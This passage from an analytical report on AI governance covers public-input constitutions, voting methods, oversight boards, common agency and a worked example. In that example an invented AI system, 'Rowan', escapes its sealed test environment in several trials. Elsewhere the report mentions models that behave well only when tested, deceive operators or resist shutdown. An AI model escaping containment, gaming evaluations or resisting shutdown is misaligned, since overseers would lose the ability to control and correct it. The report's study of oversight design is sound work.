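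The result for harmlessness is less clear. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent, but the public model scored 0 and the developer's scored 22, a difference they call only just statistically significant. These are Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the gap is small. In their discussion, they treat the higher score as better, but a table in the paper labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

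The reduction in bias may also have come from what the rules said rather than who wrote them. Anthropic could have added a line about disability to its constitution without consulting anyone, but it had not done so, while the thousand members of the public it consulted did. This supports the argument that different groups notice different problems, though a developer can benefit from their suggestions without giving them any power.

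The public's rules also changed what the model refused to discuss. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the developer's model refused to answer. When asked about legalising murder, the public model tended to argue against it, while the developer's model tended to avoid the subject. Whether a lower refusal rate makes a model safer or more dangerous depends on which questions it starts to answer.

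The public model declined to answer questions about political opinions more often than the other model did, so its answers resembled Americans' views slightly less. This isn't necessarily a failure, since many people may want a chatbot that doesn't give political opinions.

Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. This is a serious gap for safety, because even a well-written rule cannot make a model safer if the model does not follow it.

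### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI chose. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

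Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and the company did not check the final proposals with the participants. The reviewers considered dangers that the survey couldn't reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow someone to manipulate people on a large scale. That is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but it means the participants could only advise OpenAI. The company did not report whether the changes made its models safer.

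OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt public suggestions about rules with more authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules with the most authority, which users and customers can't override, include those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that are most important for limiting severe risks. OpenAI staff still approved all final changes in 2026.

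*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out why people prefer one answer to another. OpenAI's team paired contested prompts with written criteria for judging the answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the team had not used to create them, and revealed behavioural differences within the GPT-5 family. The method could help outsiders check whether a model reflects what the public asked for, but an answer that people prefer may still be dangerous.

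### What to do when people disagree

The method for combining opinions can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were unpleasant. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

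The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways. The middle column below shows what would happen to an answer that two people rated 1 (clearly not toxic) and a third rated 5 (clearly toxic).

| Method | What the model learns from | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 2 | −0.229 |
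| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 1 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | Nothing | −0.039 |

Training a model on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training it on the majority vote. Part of the advantage may come from having about three times as many ratings to learn from. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one per answer. An average still reflects a strong objection that a majority vote would discard.

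The unanimity rule did worst. If one person found an answer toxic, the rule removed that answer from the training data, so the model was never trained on the objection. On a board that requires unanimity, by contrast, one objection blocks a release.

Adding a second value to the training also made it less effective at reducing toxicity. Toxicity fell by 0.243 when the models learned only from toxicity ratings, but by 0.159 when they also learned from ratings of emotional awareness. Nobody had argued in favour of toxicity, so the second aim itself seems to have weakened the first. The same could happen to a safety rule in a long public constitution.

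These models were small, and another AI model scored their answers, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues didn't train a model on a developer's own ratings, so their study compares ways of using public input but can't show whether public input is safer than a developer's judgement.

Even with honest votes, the counting method can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, with eight putting A first, nine B and six C:

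- If each option gets points for its place in every ranking, C wins.
- If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes transfer, A wins.
- If the options compete in pairs, the majorities go round in a circle, and setting aside the narrowest result makes B the winner.

A developer that chose the method after seeing the votes could choose the outcome. Publishing the method beforehand would prevent this.

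Larger disagreements may call for something other than a single set of rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written responses from people in 75 countries. About 49% asked for truthfulness, but fewer than a quarter asked for most other values, and some people wanted safety guardrails while others rejected them. The American participants in the constitution experiment agreed much more, but they were voting on statements they were shown, and people can agree with a value they wouldn't have thought to mention.

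One alternative is to make the distribution of a model's answers match the distribution of people's values. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried this. The approach could work well for questions of taste or politics, but it would be a mistake for dangerous requests. If 5% of people thought a model should help build a weapon, a model that matched public opinion exactly would help one time in 20.

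### Can the public write safe rules?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule, and majorities sometimes support rules that harm other people. Huang and colleagues' scoring formula reduces this danger, but only if the software identifies the threatened minority as a separate group. If a rule would hurt 10% of each group, and those people all voted against it while everyone else voted for it, the rule would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is well above the cut-off.

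Averaging people's preferences can hide the same kind of objection. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that current training methods smooth over legitimate differences between groups, but accepts that developers could design methods that preserve them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing a constitution with voting systems that elect several winners, like those some countries use for their parliaments. Under a proportional system, a tenth of the voters could choose about a tenth of the rules.

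That would help a reckless minority as much as a vulnerable one. For rules about severe harm, it would probably be safer to let a group object to a particular rule and require an answer, or veto the rule.

A careful developer can also reject harmful proposals itself. Huang and colleagues removed hateful statements before the vote, and OpenAI doesn't let users override its most important safety rules. These protections are useful, but they rely on the developer's judgement, which public input was supposed to supplement.

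Lay participants may also miss technical hazards. Few people would think to write a rule about a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The surveys made hazards harder to spot by giving participants little context. Huang and colleagues didn't show participants how a model would behave under different principles. OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged each kind of behaviour separately, so they might have approved of erotica without thinking about children's safety.

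More time and expert advice would help. For example, the public could decide how much risk of a particular harm is acceptable, and engineers could estimate whether a model exceeds that level. Laypeople can also notice things that technical methods miss. In OpenAI's project, a researcher read participants' comments on one conversation and concluded that they would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated analysis had missed.

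Developers can also ignore public input. OpenAI published its survey data, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did. Publishing the data makes it more embarrassing to ignore the public, but it doesn't require the company to do what the public asked.

### Why writing the rules doesn't control the system

Bachmann and colleagues describe an AI system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is what one stakeholder wants, and Y is the system's answer. The developer decides what f is, so they don't count it as one of the n stakeholders. The developer could choose a function that ignores every P, in which case all the stakeholders would have equal influence only because none of them had any.

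One proposed test is for researchers to compare the system's answers with and without the stakeholders' input and ask the stakeholders which they prefer. If the answers are the same, the input made no difference. If the stakeholders prefer the answers produced without their input, something has gone wrong in the process.

A developer also makes many decisions before and after it trains a model to follow rules. Before that training, it chooses the data, the design and the training goals, which largely determine what the model can do. In the constitution experiment, changing the rules made almost no difference to the models' scores for knowledge and maths. A rule suggested by the public might make a model less likely to help a hacker, but the model could still have the knowledge that a hacker needs.

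After training, the developer decides whether the model has passed its tests and what tools and information to give it. The model's behaviour may also differ from its written rules. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the Spec and can have unexpected effects in new situations. The public survey also did not cover OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals with the most dangerous abilities.

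Helping to write a model's rules also doesn't give people the right to stop a test. For example, a better rule from the public about how ChatGPT discusses hacking wouldn't have let anyone outside OpenAI halt the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

For these reasons, Bachmann and colleagues want the public to have a say at several stages. Before development starts, stakeholders could agree on tests and limits a system must meet before anyone uses it. They would also decide whether the finished system had met them if that was unclear.

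One proposal is to set a numerical limit at the median, the middle value when all the answers are put in order. If three groups would accept a yearly risk of serious harm of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the median is 1% and the average is about 2%. If the most permissive group exaggerated and asked for 50%, the average would rise to 17%, but the median would stay at 1%. A binding limit set this way would give the public real power over a release, which no participant in these trials had.

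### Dangerous abilities and release decisions

The experiments mostly measured whether models gave biased or toxic answers, whether they refused to answer, or whether people liked what they wrote. None measured whether rules based on public input affect how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also didn't test whether a model would deceive its operators, copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off.

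Researchers could test some of this with existing methods. They could train several pairs of models, one in each pair on public rules and the other on developer rules, then give both the safety tests that companies already use for dangerous behaviour. A public constitution that stressed honesty might make a model less likely to deceive its operators, while one that stressed helpfulness might make it too willing to follow a dangerous request. If the rules mainly affected conversation, a model working alone for hours with access to other computers might behave much the same under either set.

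Release decisions would need a different experiment. Researchers could take old test reports on models whose flaws are now known and give them to panels of developers, panels of members of the public, and mixed panels. Each panel would decide whether to release each model without knowing what happened next. The researchers could then count how many unsafe models each panel approved and how many safe ones it refused.

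Opinion polls suggest that the public panels might be cautious. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But people give up nothing by supporting a standard in a poll. A panel with real power would have to read a technical report, decide whether to believe it, and sometimes refuse a product that its own members wanted to use.

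## How does shared control fail, and what prevents it?

A panel with a legal veto over releases could still fail to block a dangerous model. Its members may see only what the developer chooses to show them, or each may assume that someone else has checked the tests. A stricter panel might refuse for so long that the developer's engineers leave and build the model elsewhere. Better rules can prevent much of this, but they require money, time or expertise, and some create new weaknesses.

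### Outsiders who depend on the company

Much of the evidence about weak outsiders comes from multi-stakeholder initiatives, voluntary bodies in which companies, campaign groups and sometimes governments set standards for products such as cotton, palm oil and toys. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity, a research group that began at Harvard Law School, reviewed 40 of these initiatives, which together had more than 10,000 member companies. The report concluded that they were good places to learn and build trust but did not protect people from abuse.

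Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both industry and campaign groups. Only 13% included the people affected, such as farm workers or families living near a mine, and MSI Integrity's *Influence* reports that these people never held a majority. An earlier survey, *The New Regulators MSI Database Report* (2018), found that 40% of initiatives over-represented one group on their governing body.

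Campaign groups usually spoke for the people who had no seat, but they were often short of money and specialist staff. When a reform required a majority or a consensus, they needed companies' votes, so companies could keep the old rules by not agreeing. Long procedures also used up the campaigners' time. A small charity with a seat on an AI board could easily spend a year arguing about the wording of one safety test.

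The review had no comparison group. Initiatives tend to appear in industries with serious abuses, so continuing abuse doesn't show that they made no difference. MSI Integrity also campaigns for companies owned by workers and communities, which may have influenced its conclusions. The bodies it studied set standards for thousands of companies, while an AI board would have only one to watch. But one of the review's findings probably applies to AI. The initiatives could achieve good results while their corporate members wanted to change, but could do little once those members no longer wanted to.

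One remedy is to pay representatives properly, let each group choose and dismiss its own, and give them a right that a court will enforce, as the unions had under the Bangladesh Accord. This is easier for staff than for the public, which has no membership list or leader. A lottery could choose ordinary people, but they would need months of training and their own technical advisers. An election might attract mainly people who already have strong views about AI.

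Money can also make an overseer dependent on the people it oversees. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron, approved its accounts and collapsed after Enron did. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people after the American regulator let Boeing check much of its own aircraft.

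Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to pay into a common fund, so that no developer pays its own supervisors. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and would have to wait before taking a job at a company they had overseen. The waiting period would discourage them from favouring a future employer, but it would also put off some of the few people who can do the work. They accept that many good candidates have worked for a developer or will do so later.

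### Missing information and token consultation

An honest, well-paid overseer can still approve a dangerous model if the developer chose all the tests. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that the planning stage of a risk assessment determines which harms it covers, which groups it involves and how much risk counts as acceptable. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A board that joins after this stage may spend its time checking careful assessments that leave out important harms.

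Outsiders should therefore choose some of the tests and see the raw results. How much access they have to the model matters as much as how long they test it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a score that counts an hour of testing in full if the tester can examine the model's internal workings, but as 0.2 of an hour if the tester can only send it requests, as an ordinary customer would. Hours count for less if the testers aren't independent. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders. Deeper access also makes leaks and theft more likely.

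Shared control can also fail through token consultation, in which participants may give good advice and still change nothing. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane and colleagues, warns about this kind of "participation-washing" and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for an AI system participate in the first sense, so a developer could truthfully announce that thousands of people had participated, even if they got little pay and had no say in how the system was used.

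Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise this work and build lasting relationships with communities instead of asking for their views once. For safety decisions, it would also help to require developers to state before a consultation what it could change, and to explain in writing afterwards why they rejected any warning. This would take little effort, but lawyers might make the explanations so cautious that nobody learned anything from them. A binding right would be more reliable but would slow decisions.

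### Several masters, one developer

Strong outsiders can get in each other's way. Economists use the term common agency when several people or organisations, the principals, try to influence one agent. In the standard analysis, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986), each principal offers the agent rewards that depend on the results, without controlling what the others offer. The agent does whatever pays best overall. Bernheim and Whinston showed that the principals get the resulting action as cheaply as possible, but that it may be the wrong action.

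Suppose investors promise an AI company's managers a $10 million bonus for releasing a model by June, while a regulator's penalties for an unsafe release would cost the managers $6 million on average. The managers would still gain $4 million on average by releasing it. If the regulator doubled the penalties, the investors could double the bonus. Both incentives would then be larger, but the model would be no safer.

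The groups could agree on one set of incentives and ban bonuses for meeting a release date. That would remove the contest, but the groups would have to bargain over the terms, and the managers might work less hard on useful products.

Common agency also tempts each group to leave the checking to others. Suppose an independent check of a model would cost 4 and be worth 10 to every group, whoever paid for it. A group in sole control would always pay. With several groups, each would prefer that another paid. If they can't coordinate and all behave alike, each will leave its decision to chance only when there is a 40% chance that none of the others will pay, because the expected loss from not paying is then 4, the same as the cost of the check. With n groups, the chance that nobody checks is 0.4^(n/(n − 1)), which is 16% with two groups, 25% with three and 32% with five.

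This is a version of what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma. Real groups can talk, so they should do better than the formula predicts, but only if they can tell whether the promised check took place. Fahad Khalil, David Martimort and Bruno Parigi studied several financiers who monitor one borrower, and found that monitoring could fall to very low levels when the financiers couldn't verify each other's efforts.

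The groups should therefore give each check to one named body, pay for it jointly and let every group see its working papers. If that body makes a mistake, however, all the groups may rely on it. For the AI system's most dangerous abilities, it may be worth paying a second team to repeat the tests without seeing the first team's results.

### Nobody answers for a joint decision

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. The person at the top may not have known enough, and the people below may have had too little power. An AI board could create the same problem if the developer relied on the board's approval, the board relied on the inspectors' report, and the inspectors had only answered the questions the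 developer asked.

Thompson argued that officials should answer for what they personally contributed, and that other people's involvement doesn't excuse them. He opposed automatically blaming either the leader or the whole group. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to organisations. It would divide responsibility according to each one's actual control over a model, access to information and ability to respond. A cloud company that can cut off a model within minutes would have duties that a university adviser wouldn't.

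Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a written record before anyone acts on an important decision. It would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. It would name anyone who overruled a warning, but the names of junior staff who objected would go only to the supervisor. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as classing an incident as minor, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions.

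Naming the people responsible for a decision can make them too careful. A surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients, and an official who fears public blame might refuse every new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this pressure by judging people on whether they considered the evidence and answered the objections, not on whether the decision turned out well. After a disaster, though, the public may not accept that distinction.

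### Deadlock and deals

Shared control can fail in an emergency if a committee takes so long to agree that one has begun that it is already over. Stock exchanges deal with this by setting in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops automatically, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Mehta proposes something similar for AI models that developers use internally. If a test showed that a model had crossed a declared danger threshold, controls would tighten at once. Working groups for particular threats, such as hacking or loss of control, would already have instructions on what to do next. Employees of the developer that reported the problem would have to stand aside.

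Automatic rules work only for dangers that somebody thought of beforehand. They also depend on a threshold, which interrupts harmless work if it is too low and misses real danger if it is too high. Engineers may also learn to keep test scores just below the threshold. A person with the right to order an emergency stop should therefore also remain on duty.

Groups can also agree too easily, by trading votes. Suppose investors, staff and the public each have one vote. Investors want to release a model, and staff want to use it for risky experiments inside the company. Each proposal would benefit the group that wants it by 8, but harm the other insider group by 3 and the public by 10. If each group votes only for proposals that benefit it, both fail by two votes to one. But if investors and staff support each other's proposals, both pass, leaving each insider group 5 better off and the public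 20 worse off.

A public veto would prevent this exchange. A weaker protection is to decide each proposal on a separate date and require members to explain their votes using evidence about that proposal, but neither rule can stop private promises. Banning all deals would go too far, since some make caution easier. For example, staff who would lose their jobs if a project ended might accept its cancellation in return for other work.

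### Leaving to build elsewhere

Companies, states or employees who dislike a shared decision may leave. MSI Integrity found that companies in multi-stakeholder initiatives sometimes withdrew when they didn't want to correct abuses. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI developers to be tempted to do the same. A company that had promised to obey an outside supervisor could cancel the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country if having to stop threatened years of investment.

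If a shared board overrules a company's engineers, they could leave with much of their knowledge and start a company that they alone control. A cautious decision at the first company might then lead to a less cautious one at the second. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence shortly after he left OpenAI in 2024. These cases show that experienced people can start a rival, but no shared board had overruled them, so the cases don't show how often shared control would drive people to do so.

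The people who leave may be the ones who were most worried. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that those who care most about quality may leave a declining organisation first, which deprives it of its strongest critics. The resignations from Axon's ethics board had this effect.

Contracts that stop employees from joining a rival would be a poor remedy. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most of them, and they could trap employees who want to leave because a project is dangerous. A law that covered every developer would give employees less reason to leave for a rival, at least one in the same country. Until such a law exists, Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to deal only with supervised developers.

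They would also delay the strictest rules until a set number of developers had signed, as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. No company would then have to slow down alone. But the last company needed to reach that number could demand concessions, and the strictest rules would protect nobody until it signed.

### Intelsat and ITER

It is harder to keep members from leaving when they are states, because no court can force a powerful government to stay. Intelsat and ITER are two earlier projects in which states have shared a technology. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. ITER is an unfinished experimental fusion reactor in southern France.

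*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends the satellite network Intelsat as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.

Intelsat based votes on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States had 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States had to persuade some Europeans. For some of those decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch for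 60 days but couldn't prevent it if those three countries sided with the United States.

The first satellite was launched in April 1965, eight months after the members signed, and the network covered the world by 1969. Members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they knew what would happen after 60 days.

ITER has been much slower. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 the organisation moved the start of research to 2034. The most important decisions need unanimity, and the members supply most of the reactor's parts, partly so that their industries can learn how to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, split the work on the steel sections of the reactor vessel.

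A 2013 management review criticised slow decisions and poor cooperation between the central office and the members' national agencies. A new director, Bernard Bigot, got more authority in 2015. The later delays also had other causes, including the pandemic, misshapen vessel sections and cracked cooling pipes.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the voting rules. Engineers had already flown communications satellites when Intelsat began, and the American company that managed it had ordered the first satellite before the members signed. Nobody had built a reactor like ITER. Neither project is direct evidence of whether shared control reduces risk. Intelsat faced no comparable danger, and at ITER the French nuclear regulator, not the members' council, held up assembly of the reactor in 2022 until the organisation answered its safety questions.

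Intelsat's speed also required the other members to accept American dominance, which they did partly because they could renegotiate later. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and its company lost the right to manage the system. Accepting less influence at first in exchange for more later was reasonable for satellites, but the early decisions about AI may be the most dangerous ones, so influence gained later might come too late to protect anyone.

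### Proposals for a shared AI project

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites ITER, the International Space Station and CERN as inspirations for a joint AI project. It suggests that putting much of frontier development in one international institution could make safety and security easier to ensure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific, although its author calls it a work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

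| | Intelsat in 1964 | ITER | Forethought's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member | United States, 60.1% of votes | European Union, about 45% of building costs | United States, 52% of votes |
| Important decisions | United States plus 12.5% of votes | Unanimity | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| After a long disagreement | Some decisions need only 8.5% more | Talks continue | No special rule |
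| Who builds it | Companies that win contracts | Mainly the members | One or more companies under contract |

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join. The members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that defied the ban would lose access to AI-related trade. This would give rivals a reason to stay, though a country close to building AGI might decide it no longer needed the trade.

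Releasing a model would require the larger majority, but starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. Unless the project's safety policy said otherwise, the United States could approve a run with its own 52%, which is close to single-group control.

Even the two-thirds majority might not restrain the United States. The plan reserves 23% of the shares for new members. Companies can buy these shares but can't vote with them. If companies bought them all and the organisation counted only the remaining 77%, the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The United States would then need other countries' support only because two-thirds of the founders must also agree. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that second condition. The omission may be an oversight, but it could remove the allies' power over releases.

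The proposal also gives members physical means of control. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take the model and leave. But they would also give spies nine governments to target, and one government might be able to halt the project to win an unrelated dispute. Forethought lists slow bureaucracy and weaker security among the main drawbacks of an international project.

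*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would limit AI development. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of its executive council, and both would have to agree to any "proactive" decision. The council would also approve special inspections. If approving one counts as a proactive decision, either country could block an inspection of itself. It would be safer to let an inspection go ahead unless both countries rejected it, but perhaps neither would sign a treaty on those terms.

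### Testing a power to stop

A developer can describe an impressive veto that nobody will ever use. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a test for telling real powers from decorative ones. A developer that claims somebody can stop its system should provide four things:

- A named person who has the authority and can later explain the decision. A committee or job title isn't enough.
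- The date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- A number that somebody else can check, such as how many decisions changed after an objection.
- A stop that the person has used, or has tested while independent observers watched. If neither has happened, the developer should say so.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would pass only part of this test. The date it received its power is known, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has said he requested two delays. But the power belongs to the committee rather than to Kolter, and there is no public record of which decisions changed. A request for a delay is also weaker evidence than an actual stop.

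Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no developer seems to have described who outside the company can stop any of its actions. That criticism is fair unless OpenAI's foundation counts as an outsider, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The number of times a supervisor stops a developer doesn't reliably show how well the supervision works. Many stops could mean that the supervisor is alert, or that the developer keeps making dangerous proposals. The developer could also raise the number by inventing easy cases for the supervisor to win. The number of decisions that changed after an objection is harder to interpret but probably more useful, because a good objection may make a stop unnecessary.

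A successful drill would show that the switch works and that the right people answer the phone, but not that they would be brave enough to use it when billions of dollars were at stake. Swiss regulators had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used many of their broad powers over it. They never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The test takes few resources, and a developer could publish its answers without waiting for its rivals. But nobody has shown that the test prevents accidents. Three of its authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the test.

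### A worked example

The following allocation is an untested illustration for an invented system called Rowan. One company builds Rowan. Its employees elect a staff council, and a government safety agency has its own testers. A lottery chooses twelve members of the public for a public board, which has technical advisers. A levy on all AI developers pays for the board and its advisers. A law makes everyone's rights binding on the company and on any firm that hosts Rowan.

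| Decision | Who proposes | Who must consent | Who may stop it | Deadline | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Company | Agency | Company or agency | 30 days | The run doesn't start |
| Internal use | Company | Agency and staff council | Company, agency or staff council | 14 days | Rowan stays in a sealed test environment |
| Release | Company | Agency and public board | Agency or public board | 60 days, plus one extension of 30 | Rowan isn't released |
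| Emergency stop | Any group's duty officer | Nobody | Any group's duty officer | Immediate; lasts 72 hours | Rowan returns in restricted form |
| Full restart | Company | Agency and public board | Agency or public board | 21 days | Rowan stays restricted |
| Rule change | Any group | Company, agency and public board to loosen a rule; any two of them to tighten it | A court, if the change is unlawful | 90 days | The old rule continues, but expires two years after its adoption |

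In restricted form, Rowan can answer existing customers' questions, but it can't use the internet, operate other software or help with the company's research. If a rule expires, Rowan also runs in this form until the groups agree on a new one. The agency can extend a complete stop to 30 days if it publishes its reasons. Each group names the person who is responsible for its decision.

Users have no separate vote, because another group would add bargaining and might leave the checking to others. The agency must run the safety tests itself, and the public board's advisers can see all the results. The staff council can send warnings directly to the agency and the board, but it can't block a release because many employees own shares and might trade their votes.

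Suppose the company proposes to release Rowan as an agent that can operate customers' computers. The head of research signs the proposal. On day 18 the agency reports that Rowan escaped from its sealed test environment in 3 of 200 trials. Employees are already using Rowan, so the staff council's duty officer orders an emergency stop that afternoon. Three days later Rowan returns in restricted form, and the research team has to work without its agents.

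The company repairs the fault and says it has solved the problem. On day 32 an engineer tells the staff council that the repair blocks only the escape route the testers found. The council passes on the warning without naming her. Meanwhile, the company offers to pay for twenty health clinics if the public board consents. The board has to publish the offer and ignore it.

On day 45 the agency accepts the repair and consents, but the public board refuses. Under the rules, the board must say what evidence would change its mind. Its advisers ask for 600 new trials without an escape, which would give 95% confidence that the true escape rate was below 0.5%. The company agrees to the tests and asks for the 30-day extension.

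Rowan escapes once, a rate of about 0.17%, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 0.8%. The company argues that one escape in 600 is a great improvement and that a rival will release a similar agent within weeks. The board still refuses. On day 80 the company proposes to release Rowan only as a chatbot, with no access to customers' computers, and the agency and the board both consent on day 88. Two days later, the original proposal fails because the extension has run out.

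The company loses several large customers, and four engineers leave to join the rival. If Rowan was safe enough for ordinary work, the board has made a false refusal. The trials were designed to tempt Rowan to escape, so it would probably escape less often in normal use. But if customers gave it 100,000 tasks a day and it escaped as often as in the final trials, it would escape about 170 times a day. The company could have released Rowan on day 45 if the agency had been in sole control.
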